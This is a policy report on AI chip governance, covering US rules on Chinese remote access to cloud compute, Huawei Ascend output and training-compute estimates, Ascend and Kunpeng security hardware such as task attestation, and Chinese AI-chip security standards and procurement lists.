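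A location check cannot detect an improper rental, because the chip is where its export licence allows it to be. Renting was also legal until last month. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have needed licences to obtain advanced chips since November 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026), but the same companies could use the chips remotely in somebody else's data centre. The gap dates from a 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules did not cover cloud computing.

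Chinese companies use Nvidia chips located abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use distant chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with them. That delay should matter little if all the chips in a run are in the same place, since they exchange results with one another rather than with China.

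*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60% to China's computing power. In August a US agency began mapping these rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked this review to the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

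The US government closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

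"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) uses the same conversion, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, total about 50 times the threshold.

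Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out:

- The threshold applies across "linked" data centres that share work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot escape it by spreading one customer over several connected buildings.
- It covers later changes in use. An operator that bought chips for a Japanese customer may need a licence before switching them to a Chinese one.
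- Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.
- Suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.

The rule does not ban renting as such. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely abandoned its old position on cloud computing. The legal duty still depends on whether a chip moves or its use changes, and on what the supplier knows. A usage meter in the chip could show how much work the chip had done but not who had paid for it. Officials need the cloud company's customer records to find that out, which is why ChinaTalk argues for a "know your customer"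 requirement.

The rule could also make Chinese developers harder to govern through Western chips. Rented machines supply 36% of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count, and they are in countries where American officials can ask for records and inspections. If the rule stops Chinese companies from renting these machines, a larger share of the companies' remaining computing power will come from Chinese-designed chips. The companies cannot replace the rented capacity quickly, though, because it exceeds the combined capacity of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

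### Whether buyers would switch to Ascend

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US export controls a "failure" in May 2025. Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*, reports that chip executives such as Huang argue that the controls reduce American companies' sales and encourage China to develop its own chips. A milder version of this argument applies to governance features. Nvidia and AMD would have to build the features and support them for years while Huawei would pay nothing, and some foreign buyers would prefer a chip that does not report to the US government.

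The main reply is that Huawei has too few chips to sell. It recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. According to McGuire, the 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips promised to the United Arab Emirates for 2025 in a single American deal had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. He found no Chinese company that owned a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

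A foreign buyer who rejected Nvidia could therefore get a large number of Ascends only if Huawei took them from Chinese customers. That would earn Huawei money and influence, but it would leave less computing power in China, which is the aim of American export controls. Nvidia would probably lose little in the meantime because it could sell the chips to somebody else. McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand.

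More Ascend exports have been announced so far than sold. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said that a national AI programme would run on Ascend chips, which would have been their first deployment outside China. Her office withdrew the remark within days, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia. In September 2026 Huawei was still exploring the Malaysian and Egyptian markets, as part of a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad.

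The Malaysian announcement came a week after the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could breach export controls. The guidance first applied to their use "anywhere in the world", but the department then removed that phrase and said it was only alerting the industry to the risks of Chinese processors. China's commerce ministry responded by threatening legal action against anyone who helped carry out the American measures. A data-centre company with business in both countries could therefore face legal risk whether it used Ascends or publicly refused them on American advice.

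The shortage protects American vendors only while it lasts. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make between 12 and 18 million H100e in 2030, enough to supply foreign customers on a large scale. Nvidia would then lose more sales over features that buyers dislike than it does now. Features they want for their own security, such as proof that nobody has tampered with the firmware, would hurt sales less.

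### Regulating companies at home

Chinese chips matter least when a Western government is trying to detect unreported training by its own companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. These companies don't need Huawei's Ascend chips. A developer that wanted to use Ascends to escape American supervision would probably have to rent them in China, where they are already scarce.

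American chips are the larger gap for an American regulator. Google owns computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100s, and almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, the accelerators it designs mainly for its own data centres. These TPUs have over four times the computing power of all the Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's count. A law that requires features only in exported chips would not cover any TPU that stays in the United States. Congress could close this gap with a domestic law, without Beijing's consent.

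### Why a small share can still be too much

The case for leaving Chinese chips out is weakest when the goal is mutual restraint, because those chips belong to one of the two countries that an agreement is supposed to restrain. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement has to control any collection of chips large enough to be used to break it. Whether Huawei's chips meet that description depends on how large a model somebody could train on them, not on Huawei's share of world production.

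The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips sustain in practice, after the time they spend waiting for data or recovering from faults. Suppose a developer had all 880,000 H100e that Huawei will produce in 2026. Each H100e performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the result is

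880,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

A tenth of the chips would give 2.3 × 10²⁶.

Leading developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, so any comparison with the largest runs of late 2026 relies on estimates. Outside analysts estimate that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. McGuire reports that the largest runs have grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that growth continued, the largest would now take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. This may be too high, because on the assumptions above such a run would occupy 1.5 million H100e, nearly all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

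Huawei's full 2026 chip output could therefore support a training run more than four times the size of Grok 4's and a little over half the size of the projected largest run today. A tenth of that output could support a run nearly half the size of Grok 4's.

Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, but it will about equal the computing power that OpenAI was using for all its research, including training, at the end of 2025. OpenAI divided its computing power that year about equally between research and serving users, and half of its fleet at the end of the year was about 870,000 H100e. OpenAI has grown since, and plans to spend about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025.

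The result depends on several assumptions, and most of the realistic changes reduce it.

| Case | H100e | Utilisation | Days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's full 2026 output | 880,000 | 30% | 100 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Without the 950PR, whose memory is too slow for training | 505,000 | 30% | 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 121,000 | 30% | 100 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
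| A tenth of full output, for twice as long | 88,000 | 30% | 200 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| A tenth of full output | 88,000 | 30% | 100 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| A tenth of full output, with poor software | 88,000 | 15% | 100 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

The full-output case is unrealistic as a single project because it would require collecting about 1.5 million chips from hundreds of customers and getting them to work together. DeepSeek's failure to complete a training run on Ascends also shows that even 15% utilisation is not guaranteed.

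One owner could realistically hold a tenth of the output. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would give it about 81,000 H100e. It intends to use them to run models rather than train them, but an inspector could not tell which it was doing by counting chips. If DeepSeek managed to train on them at 30% utilisation, it could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

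Every case in the table exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's law on frontier AI begins to apply. On the same assumptions as the first calculation, reaching that level takes about 39,000 H100e, or 4.4% of Huawei's output for the year. An agreement that prohibited training above 10²⁶ operations but did not cover Ascends would leave China with enough chips for more than 20 prohibited training runs at once.

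Export controls, by contrast, are meant to keep Chinese developers behind American ones. If the largest American runs keep growing fourfold each year while Chinese production grows more slowly, a fixed number of Ascends matters less to that contest. An agreement sets a limit that does not rise with Nvidia's output. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that dangerous capabilities may require less computing power as developers find more efficient methods, so the limit may have to fall.

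A lower limit would make the excluded chips harder to find as well as more useful. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in 100 days takes only about 3,900 H100e. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. Even if Ascends used twice as much power as H100s for the same work, a data centre with 3,900 H100e of Ascends would use less than 10 megawatts.

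Supporters of starting with Western chips can reply that an agreement need not rely on features in every chip. Inspectors could check Huawei's Ascend chips externally by measuring power and network activity, while using built-in features on Western chips that engineers had already tested in ordinary use. Early work on Nvidia's chips would then help a later agreement even if Huawei never adopted the same design.

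Governance can reasonably begin with Western-designed chips, but it should also extend to Chinese ones. An agreement that covered only Western designs would apply to nearly all the computing power of American developers and about half of the computing power located in China. The Western-designed chips in China would be difficult to cover in practice, because smugglers brought in many of them and the buyers have little reason to declare them. The United States would accept limits on its own companies while China kept enough unmonitored chips to exceed those limits.

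## Security hardware inside Huawei Ascend and other Chinese accelerators

Huawei's Ascend chips already contain some of the hardware a governance feature needs. Researchers at the company's Zurich laboratory have used it in a prototype that proves which firmware a chip is running and checks the work the host server sends to the chip. However, the prototype runs on a chip from 2019, and Huawei has released few details about the security of its current accelerators. Even less is public about chips from other Chinese designers.

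### The Ascend 910A

The clearest account of an Ascend chip's security hardware comes from the people who built the prototype. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, presented the first version. They renamed it GuardAIn in a revised paper, *GUARDAIN*, for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The prototype uses the Ascend 910A, which has these main parts:

- Thirty-two AI Cores do the arithmetic of neural networks.
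- Four AI CPUs, which are general-purpose Arm cores, handle other work. They have special instructions for encryption.
- A control CPU starts the chip, runs its firmware and manages the connection to the host server.
- A task scheduler takes jobs from a queue in the chip's memory and sends each one to an AI Core or an AI CPU.
- A hardware security module stores secret keys and performs cryptographic operations with them.
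- A memory-management unit determines which parts of the chip's memory the host can reach.

Software on the host divides a model into tasks. Each task is one step, such as multiplying two matrices, and includes the memory address of the small program, called an operator, that carries it out. The host copies the operators and the model's parameters into the chip's memory, writes the tasks into the queue and sends a command to start.

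Without further protection, the host can read the model and the data at any time, and can add, remove or reorder tasks. GuardAIn is meant for cloud services where this is unacceptable because one company owns the model, a second party supplies the data, a third runs the servers, and none of them trusts the others.

### How the prototype checks a computation

The model's owner and the user each share a different secret key with the chip. They use these keys to encrypt their material and make authentication tags. A tag is a short code computed from data and a key, and anyone with the same key can use the tag to check that the data has not changed.

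1. During manufacturing, Huawei burns a secret root key into fuses on the chip. The chip derives its other keys from this one, and the design assumes that nobody can read it out.
2. When the chip starts, the control CPU checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware and records a measurement of it.
3. The model's owner and the user each agree on a key with the chip through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the key secret even though the messages pass through the host. The chip also sends its signed firmware version, so both can tell if the cloud operator has installed an old or altered one.
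4. The model's owner encrypts the parameters and operators, tags each operator, and makes one more tag for the whole sequence. The encrypted model goes to the host, and the sequence tag also goes to the user.
5. The host copies the model into the chip's memory, writes the task queue, and sends the user the address of each operator. The user returns two tags, one for the list of addresses and one for the sequence tag.
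6. The host sends the command to start. The scheduler first has the control CPU remove the host's access to the model, the data and the task queue.
7. The scheduler reads the addresses in the queue and makes its own tag from them. If this differs from the user's first tag, the chip stops.
8. The AI CPUs decrypt the operators, check each one's tag, rebuild the sequence tag and compare it with the user's second tag. If everything matches, they decrypt the parameters and the data.
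9. The chip runs the model and encrypts the result with the user's key. The host then regains enough access to collect the result.

For a model with three operators, B₁, B₂ and B₃, the tags are:

bᵢ = MAC(K_M, Bᵢ)

S = MAC(K_M, b₁ ‖ b₂ ‖ b₃)

P₁ = MAC(K_D, addresses)

P₂ = MAC(K_D, S)

MAC is the function that makes a tag, K_M is the model owner's key, K_D is the user's key, and ‖ means joining data end to end. S is the sequence tag, and P₁ and P₂ are the two tags from the user.

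Dhar and colleagues call the checks in steps 7 and 8 task attestation. If the host adds a task that copies part of the model into the results, the queue contains an extra address, so the scheduler's tag no longer matches P₁. If the host keeps the addresses but replaces the operator at one of them, the comparison with P₂ fails.

### Why task attestation matters for governance

Ordinary attestation identifies a chip and its firmware, but the same approved firmware can run a chatbot or train a new model. Verifying an agreement that limits training therefore requires evidence of what the chip computes.

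Task attestation could provide some of that evidence because training and inference produce different task lists. Inference only passes data forward through the model's layers, while training also runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, then updates the parameters. For training, GuardAIn combines the forward pass, backward pass and update into one program in advance and checks the whole program. In principle, an inspector could approve a set of inference programs and have the chip block everything else. The inspector could also use a tally of completed programs to estimate how much computing the chip had done.

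The prototype would need several changes first, because it has no role for an inspector. The closest role is the user's. The user does not have the key that produced the sequence tag and cannot tell which program the tag represents, so learns only that the chip ran the program the model's owner had committed to. An inspector in the same position could confirm that a developer had not switched programs, but would have to examine the program separately to find out what it did. The developer could keep the model's parameters secret during that examination, because they are separate from the operators.

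An inspector would also need proof that the chip could not run anything outside the protected mode. Cloud customers don't need this proof, because they can refuse to send data to an unprotected chip. A government hiding a training run would use the chip outside the protected mode, so the firmware would have to apply the checks to every job, whether or not the chip's owner wanted them.

Without such changes, confidential computing could make oversight harder, because it hides customers' work from the data centre's operator, which a regulator might otherwise ask to report large training runs. Under GuardAIn, the host can still see the model's structure, which it needs to build the task list, but the model's owner can disguise the layer names.

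### The cost in speed

GuardAIn slowed most of the tested workloads very little.

| Workload | Setting | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, GPT-Neo (125 million parameters) | Input of 50 tokens | 16.03% |
| Inference, GPT-Neo (125 million parameters) | Input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Inference, Llama3-ChatQA-1.5 (8 billion parameters) | Input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |
| Training, nanoGPT (162 million parameters) | Batches of 4 | 0.16% |
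| Training, ResNet-152 (image recognition) | Batches of 256 | 0.0003% |

The time GuardAIn adds grows in proportion to the length of the input, but the model's own computation grows faster, so the relative overhead is lowest for long inputs and large models. It stayed below 0.1% for nearly all the Llama models tested.

Loading a model takes longer because the chip has to lock its memory, check the operators and decrypt the parameters. This added 0.17 seconds for GPT-Neo, or between 50% and 71% of the normal loading time. A service that keeps its model loaded has this delay only once.

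These results are a poor guide to the overhead of checking a large training run, because every test used small models on a single chip with 32 gigabytes of memory. A large run uses thousands of chips, and GuardAIn would have to encrypt most of the data they exchange. The 910A's AI CPUs can encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes a second, while the link between two 910As carries 60. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* puts the Ascend 950's links at 2,000 gigabytes a second, more than 300 times the 910A's encryption rate.

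Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the exchanges would require dedicated encryption hardware. A version for governance might need less of this hardware, because an inspector needs to know which tasks the chips are running but does not need to hide the data from the chips' owner.

### Why a treaty verifier has a harder problem

GuardAIn protects customers from a cloud operator only if the chip's manufacturer is trustworthy. Huawei programs the root key and signs the firmware, so an American inspector would have as much reason to doubt GuardAIn's checks as any other attestation from an Ascend chip. An agreement would have to specify who holds the keys before either side could rely on the chip's attestations.

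The prototype also does not address side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Dhar and colleagues argue that physical access would not help a cloud operator, because all data entering and leaving the chip is encrypted. But the chip stores the decrypted parameters in its high-bandwidth memory, so the argument holds only if nobody tampers with the chip itself, which a state laboratory could try to do by opening the package.

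GuardAIn serves only one user at a time. This matters to cloud companies that want to run several small models on one chip, but a large training job takes up whole chips anyway. A bigger obstacle for an inspector is that the code is secret. GuardAIn adds only about 2,000 lines, which a team could review, but Huawei has not released them or the rest of the firmware.

The prototype also may not work on newer chips. Huawei redesigned the AI cores for the 910B, and the 910C combines two 910B-type dies in one package, according to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* (2025). GuardAIn needed no new hardware on the 910A, so Huawei could probably adapt it, but nobody has published a test on either successor.

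### What Huawei discloses about its products

Huawei (2025) presents similar protections as product features in a security white paper. It says Ascend chips have a hardware root of trust, secure boot, and DICE, which derives a device's identity from a secret in the chip and a measurement of its firmware. The chips can report their identity and security status to a remote verifier. Huawei also describes an "NPU TEE", a trusted execution environment that prevents the host's operating system and drivers from reading the model or the user's data.

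The white paper lists two functions that could fill gaps in GuardAIn. One is encryption at full line speed on the networks that connect chips. The other is "task-level zero-trust verification", which Huawei attributes to a platform combining Ascend chips with its Kunpeng server processors. This verification may be a commercial form of task attestation.

Another product scrambles a model's parameters so that only the chip holding the matching secret can make the model usable. Huawei says this reduces speed by about 5%, or by less than 1% if the product protects only the user's data. Huawei offers the function to protect intellectual property, but tying a model to particular chips could also support an agreement that restricts where a developer may run it.

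Huawei does not specify which Ascend models have the protections it describes, and it warns customers that their purchase may not include everything in the white paper. Accounts of individual chips, such as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, concentrate on performance and do not help an inspector judge whether a chip could attest to its work.

Huawei's *查询AI CPU算子免权签持久化开关模式* documents a driver command that shows whether AI CPU operators are exempt from signature checks. The device in the example does not support the setting, and it is unclear which Ascend chips do. An inspector would want to know because GuardAIn runs part of its task attestation on the AI CPUs.

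Huawei also reports that some of the boot and security firmware has passed evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Such evaluations can rest on assumptions that would not hold under an agreement. For example, Huawei (2023) set out the basis for evaluating the firmware of a security module under the Dutch scheme, though this may not be the certificate that Huawei cites for Ascend. The module provides device identity and remote attestation. The document assumes that the module is in a network device, such as a router, in a place that no unauthorised person can enter. If a data centre's owner wanted to break an agreement, the attacker would already have authorised access to the building.

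Little public research exists on weaknesses in Ascend's security hardware, though Huawei's *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing* lists fixed vulnerabilities in the security software for its server processors. Ascend's root of trust has no known flaws, probably because few outsiders have tested it. Even Intel's SGX, a widely studied trusted execution environment, had been on sale for about three years when researchers extracted its keys in the 2018 Foreshadow attack.

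### The Kunpeng host processor

Huawei documents in more detail the security of its Arm-based Kunpeng processors, which serve as hosts in many Ascend servers. Huawei's *Hardware RoT* describes keys burned into fuses and a security module designed to withstand side-channel attacks and deliberately induced faults. According to Huawei's description of secure boot, the processor starts by computing a fingerprint of the firmware's public key and comparing it with the fingerprint in the fuses. If they match, the processor uses that key to check the next certificate in the chain, then uses that certificate to verify the rest of the boot software.

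Kunpeng servers can also use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip that records which software the server has loaded. Huawei's *Trusted Boot* gives the rule for adding to the record:

new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement of the next program)

Software can only add measurements to the record, so a malicious program cannot erase the evidence that the server loaded it.

To isolate sensitive work, Kunpeng uses TrustZone, an Arm technology that divides a processor into ordinary and secure parts. TrustZone supports only one secure part, whose small operating system is unsuitable for databases or neural-network software. *virtCCA* (2023) proposed running whole virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems) inside the secure part. Huawei now offers these confidential virtual machines on a newer version of its Kunpeng 920. According to Huawei's *Introduction*,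 a customer can check remotely that the machine is running in the protected environment and that nobody has altered it.

A confidential virtual machine still needs an accelerator for AI work. Kunpeng has a controller on the PCIe bus, which connects a processor to the devices plugged into it. The controller can reserve a device for one virtual machine and block all other software on the host from accessing it. Huawei's *Device Passthrough (Physical Functions)* cites support for unmodified devices as an advantage.

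This arrangement leaves a serious gap for an inspector. According to Huawei's *Enabling Device Passthrough*, the function "does not support device authentication", so Kunpeng isolates the accelerator without checking that it is genuine or which firmware it is running. An inspector could confirm the state of the virtual machine but would have to assume the accelerator is genuine.

The range of compatible devices shows that Kunpeng needs little information about each one. Huawei's *Enabling Confidential Device Passthrough* records that the company verified an earlier release with Nvidia's A100 and L20. Huawei's *Change Description* lists added support for a single Ascend 310P, a smaller chip for inference. For the newer Kunpeng 950, Huawei's *Specifications* lists network cards, storage drives and encryption hardware as compatible, but no AI accelerator.

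Huawei has known about the gap for years. In 2022 its open-source project for Kunpeng attestation planned to cover PCIe devices as well as servers, but that part was still in early design, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* (2022). The combined Ascend and Kunpeng platform described in the 2025 white paper is meant to have roots of trust in both chips, which could close the gap if each chip checked the other.

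### Other Chinese designers

MetaX's C500 can also run with a Kunpeng confidential virtual machine. Huawei's *Overview* describes a set-up that uses the same PCIe controller, so Huawei's processor provides the isolation, which would work even if the C500 had no root of trust of its own.

Hygon's server processors support confidential virtual machines through a feature called CSV. This gives Hygon relevant experience, but CSV on the processor does not enable its DCU accelerators to attest. It is also unclear what security features an outside verifier could use in the accelerators of Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads and the remaining designers. Many probably have some form of secure boot, since chip companies commonly use it to protect their own firmware. CSAC's *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), a Chinese industry standard for data-centre AI chips, also covers firmware security.

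An agreement could start with Ascend, which makes up most Chinese production. But the other designers' combined output for 2026 is more than five times what a developer needs to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Inspectors would have to check those chips in other ways until their designers disclosed more or added new functions.

### Comparison with Nvidia

Nvidia's confidential computing is much further along, because customers can already buy it and outside researchers can test it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) describes the H100's secure boot and hardware attestation. The newer Blackwell chips extend the protection to several GPUs working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor places a virtual machine in encrypted memory and the GPUs start in a confidential state.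 The system encrypts both the connection to the processor and the links between GPUs. A remote verifier checks one report from the processor and another from the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both pass.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) presents this combination as suitable for large-scale training, which GuardAIn cannot yet protect. But the combination requires the verifier to trust more components. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running cloud software on such machines, the host processor anchors attestation, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD processor could undermine the evidence about an Nvidia GPU. GuardAIn requires the verifier to trust only the accelerator and its firmware, which would suit an agreement in which the suspected cheater owns the host.

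The two designs also differ in what they reveal about the workload. Nvidia's GPU report covers the chip's firmware and whether it is in confidential mode. The processor's report adds a measurement of the software the virtual machine loaded at launch, which could help identify a training program but would not cover code loaded later. Dhar and colleagues compared 14 designs for protecting accelerators and found that only GuardAIn attests to the whole task list.

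Neither company designed its system to withstand a hostile owner who can attack the hardware in a laboratory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, observes that confidential computing has moved towards very low overheads, even where this weakens resistance to physical attacks. That trade-off is reasonable for cloud companies, which cooperate with the hardware manufacturer and have reputations to protect, but not for states that suspect each other of cheating.

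In the table below, "documented" means that the manufacturer or outside researchers describe the function in a product. None of the Ascend entries is confirmed for the 910C, 950 or 960.

| Function | Huawei Ascend | Other Chinese accelerators | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware root of trust | Documented | Unknown | Documented |
| Secure boot | Documented | Unknown | Documented |
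| Remote attestation of firmware | Documented; prototyped on the 910A | Unknown | Documented |
| Memory that the host cannot read | Documented; prototyped on the 910A | Documented for the MetaX C500, through a Kunpeng host | Documented |
| Encrypted links between chips | Documented in outline | Unknown | Documented on Blackwell |
| Attestation of the task list | Prototyped on the 910A | Unknown | Absent, according to Dhar and colleagues |
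| Authentication of the accelerator by the host | Absent from Kunpeng passthrough; unknown for the combined platform | Absent from Kunpeng passthrough | Documented |
| Resistance to an owner with laboratory equipment | Unknown | Unknown | Probably weak |

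## China's own rules for identifying and controlling AI chips

Chinese standards already cover some of the functions that hardware governance would need. A voluntary standard that took effect in May 2026 calls for every data-centre AI chip to have a unique identifier and to reject altered firmware updates, and it recommends an identity certificate that others can check remotely. But it does not call for chips to report their location or use. When American politicians proposed location tracking for chips sold abroad, Beijing treated the idea as a security threat.

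### What the CSAC standard asks for

The Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC) published the standard, T/CSAC 024-2025, on 28 November 2025. Twenty-three organisations drafted it, including the chip designers Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX and T-Head, and large users of computing power such as China Mobile and the AI company SenseTime.

CSAC lists 19 items. A chip must satisfy 11 of them to meet the standard. The other eight are recommendations, which manufacturers can submit for testing if they wish. The items most relevant to governance are these:

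| Function | Status | How the tester checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Required | Reads the manufacturer's documents, or a command displays the identifier |
| Debug ports that can be closed | Required | Confirms that the closing mechanism works |
| Checks on firmware updates | Required | Tries to install altered firmware |
| Rollback protection | Required | Tries to install an older version |
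| Secure on-chip storage for keys | Required | Tries to read or change the keys |
| Identity certificate from a root of trust | Recommended | Requests the certificate and verifies it |
| Boot verification | Recommended | Alters the firmware and tries to start the chip |
| Resistance to fault injection | Recommended | Makes at least 10,000 attempts to bypass secure boot |
| Resistance to side-channel attacks | Recommended | Takes at least 100,000 measurements while the chip uses its root key |
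| Trusted execution environment | Recommended | Tries to read protected memory through software and with physical probes |

A chip could meet the standard with an identifier no more secure than a printed serial number. A server's owner could program the server to report a number copied from another chip, and a remote inspector would not notice. The standard recommends a certificate backed by a secret key, which would prevent this. It requires safe storage for keys but only recommends that manufacturers put a root key there.

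Boot verification is also optional, and the recommendation allows a chip that detects altered firmware either to stop or to raise an alarm. The accompanying test is stricter, since the expected result is that the chip does not start normally. An inspector would want the stricter version, or at least a signed record of the alarm that the chip's owner could not delete.

The standard requires chips to detect lost power, broken links and damaged firmware, and to log these faults or raise an alarm. Such a log would not show whether the chip had been training a model. The standard does not mention location checks, usage meters or expiring licences.

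### How much the tests prove

The fault-injection test is among the most demanding. The tester briefly disturbs the chip's voltage, clock frequency or temperature as it starts, to try to bypass secure boot. The manufacturer has to supply a signal that shows exactly when to inject the fault, which gives the tester an advantage most attackers would lack. The tester makes at least 10,000 attempts, and the chip passes if none succeeds.

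Even so, a rare weakness could escape the test. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that 10,000 attempts all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

A chip with a weakness that works once in 10,000 attempts has about a 37% chance of passing. If the weakness works once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is about 90%. A laboratory making one attempt a second could make a million attempts in 12 days and would expect to exploit this second weakness about ten times. A pass is therefore reasonable evidence that the chip would resist an ordinary criminal, but weak evidence that it would resist a state that owned thousands of the chips and had months to work on them.

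CSAC's test of the trusted execution environment goes further than many cloud security designs because the tester also tries to read protected memory with physical probes, which is closer to what a government breaking an agreement might do. Test results for the Ascend 950 would be more useful to an inspector than the general product descriptions in Huawei's white paper.

For encryption, the manufacturer has to show a certificate from a testing centre under China's State Cryptography Administration. A foreign government that used the standard would therefore rely on a Chinese state body for part of the evidence. The foreign government could repeat most of the other tests itself if it had sample chips and some help from the manufacturer.

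### The standard's legal force

Companies in China adopt association standards voluntarily, unless a contract or regulation makes them binding. CSAC offers its standard as a technical basis for designing and using chips, and as a reference for organisations that assess or certify them.

A national body took up the same subject within weeks. TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, adopted a practice guide on the security functions of AI chips on 12 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, the guide covers the same seven areas as the CSAC standard:

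- hardware
- interfaces
- firmware
- secure storage
- cryptography
- fault detection
- data protection

The guide sorts its functions into a basic and an enhanced level. Because the two documents match closely, the enhanced level probably contains most of what CSAC recommends but does not require, including the identity certificate and boot verification. If so, a state buyer could get those functions by asking for enhanced-level chips, without waiting for a new law. The guide itself does not require anyone to build such chips.

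TC260 had already written a national standard on the security of whole AI computing platforms, GB/T 45958-2025, which CSAC cites as a reference. It took effect on 1 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard's preface lists Huawei first among the drafters (TC260, 2025). The "T" in the code marks the standard as recommended, so it too is voluntary.

Huawei has commercial reasons to help write such documents. Their protections would reassure customers who run valuable models on someone else's Ascend servers, and a standard that resembles Huawei's existing design is cheaper for Huawei to meet than for a smaller competitor.

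### The list for state buyers

Procurement gives the Chinese government a stronger hold over chip designers. On 26 May 2026, two days before the CSAC standard took effect, two state evaluation centres published the first "secure and reliable" list to include AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* describes the list as part of Anke, the certification framework for technology that state bodies buy. Seven of the ten designers introduced earlier have chips on the list.

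| Designer | Chips listed in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei HiSilicon | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 |
| Alibaba T-Head | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 |
| Biren | Biren 166 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X |
| MetaX | MXC600 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 |

Li (2026) reported in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* that Cambricon, Enflame and Kunlunxin are missing from the list. The evaluation centres gave no public reason. The three companies may not have applied, or the centres may not have finished assessing their chips. Cambricon and Enflame helped draft the CSAC standard, so their absence probably does not mean they neglect security.

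All nine chips received Level I certification, which lasts three years, and no AI chip has received a higher level. Government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure increasingly consult the list when buying, according to Digitimes' *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement*. Chip designers that want to sell to these buyers therefore have a strong reason to satisfy the evaluators, even though no law requires them to apply.

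The evaluators look at more than a chip's security functions. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) describes an assessment of both the product and its developer, from design and manufacturing to supply and maintenance. The criteria include the product's core technology and the developer's ability to keep supporting the product. They suit a government worried that foreign sanctions could cut off its suppliers. It is unclear whether the evaluators also used the CSAC tests.

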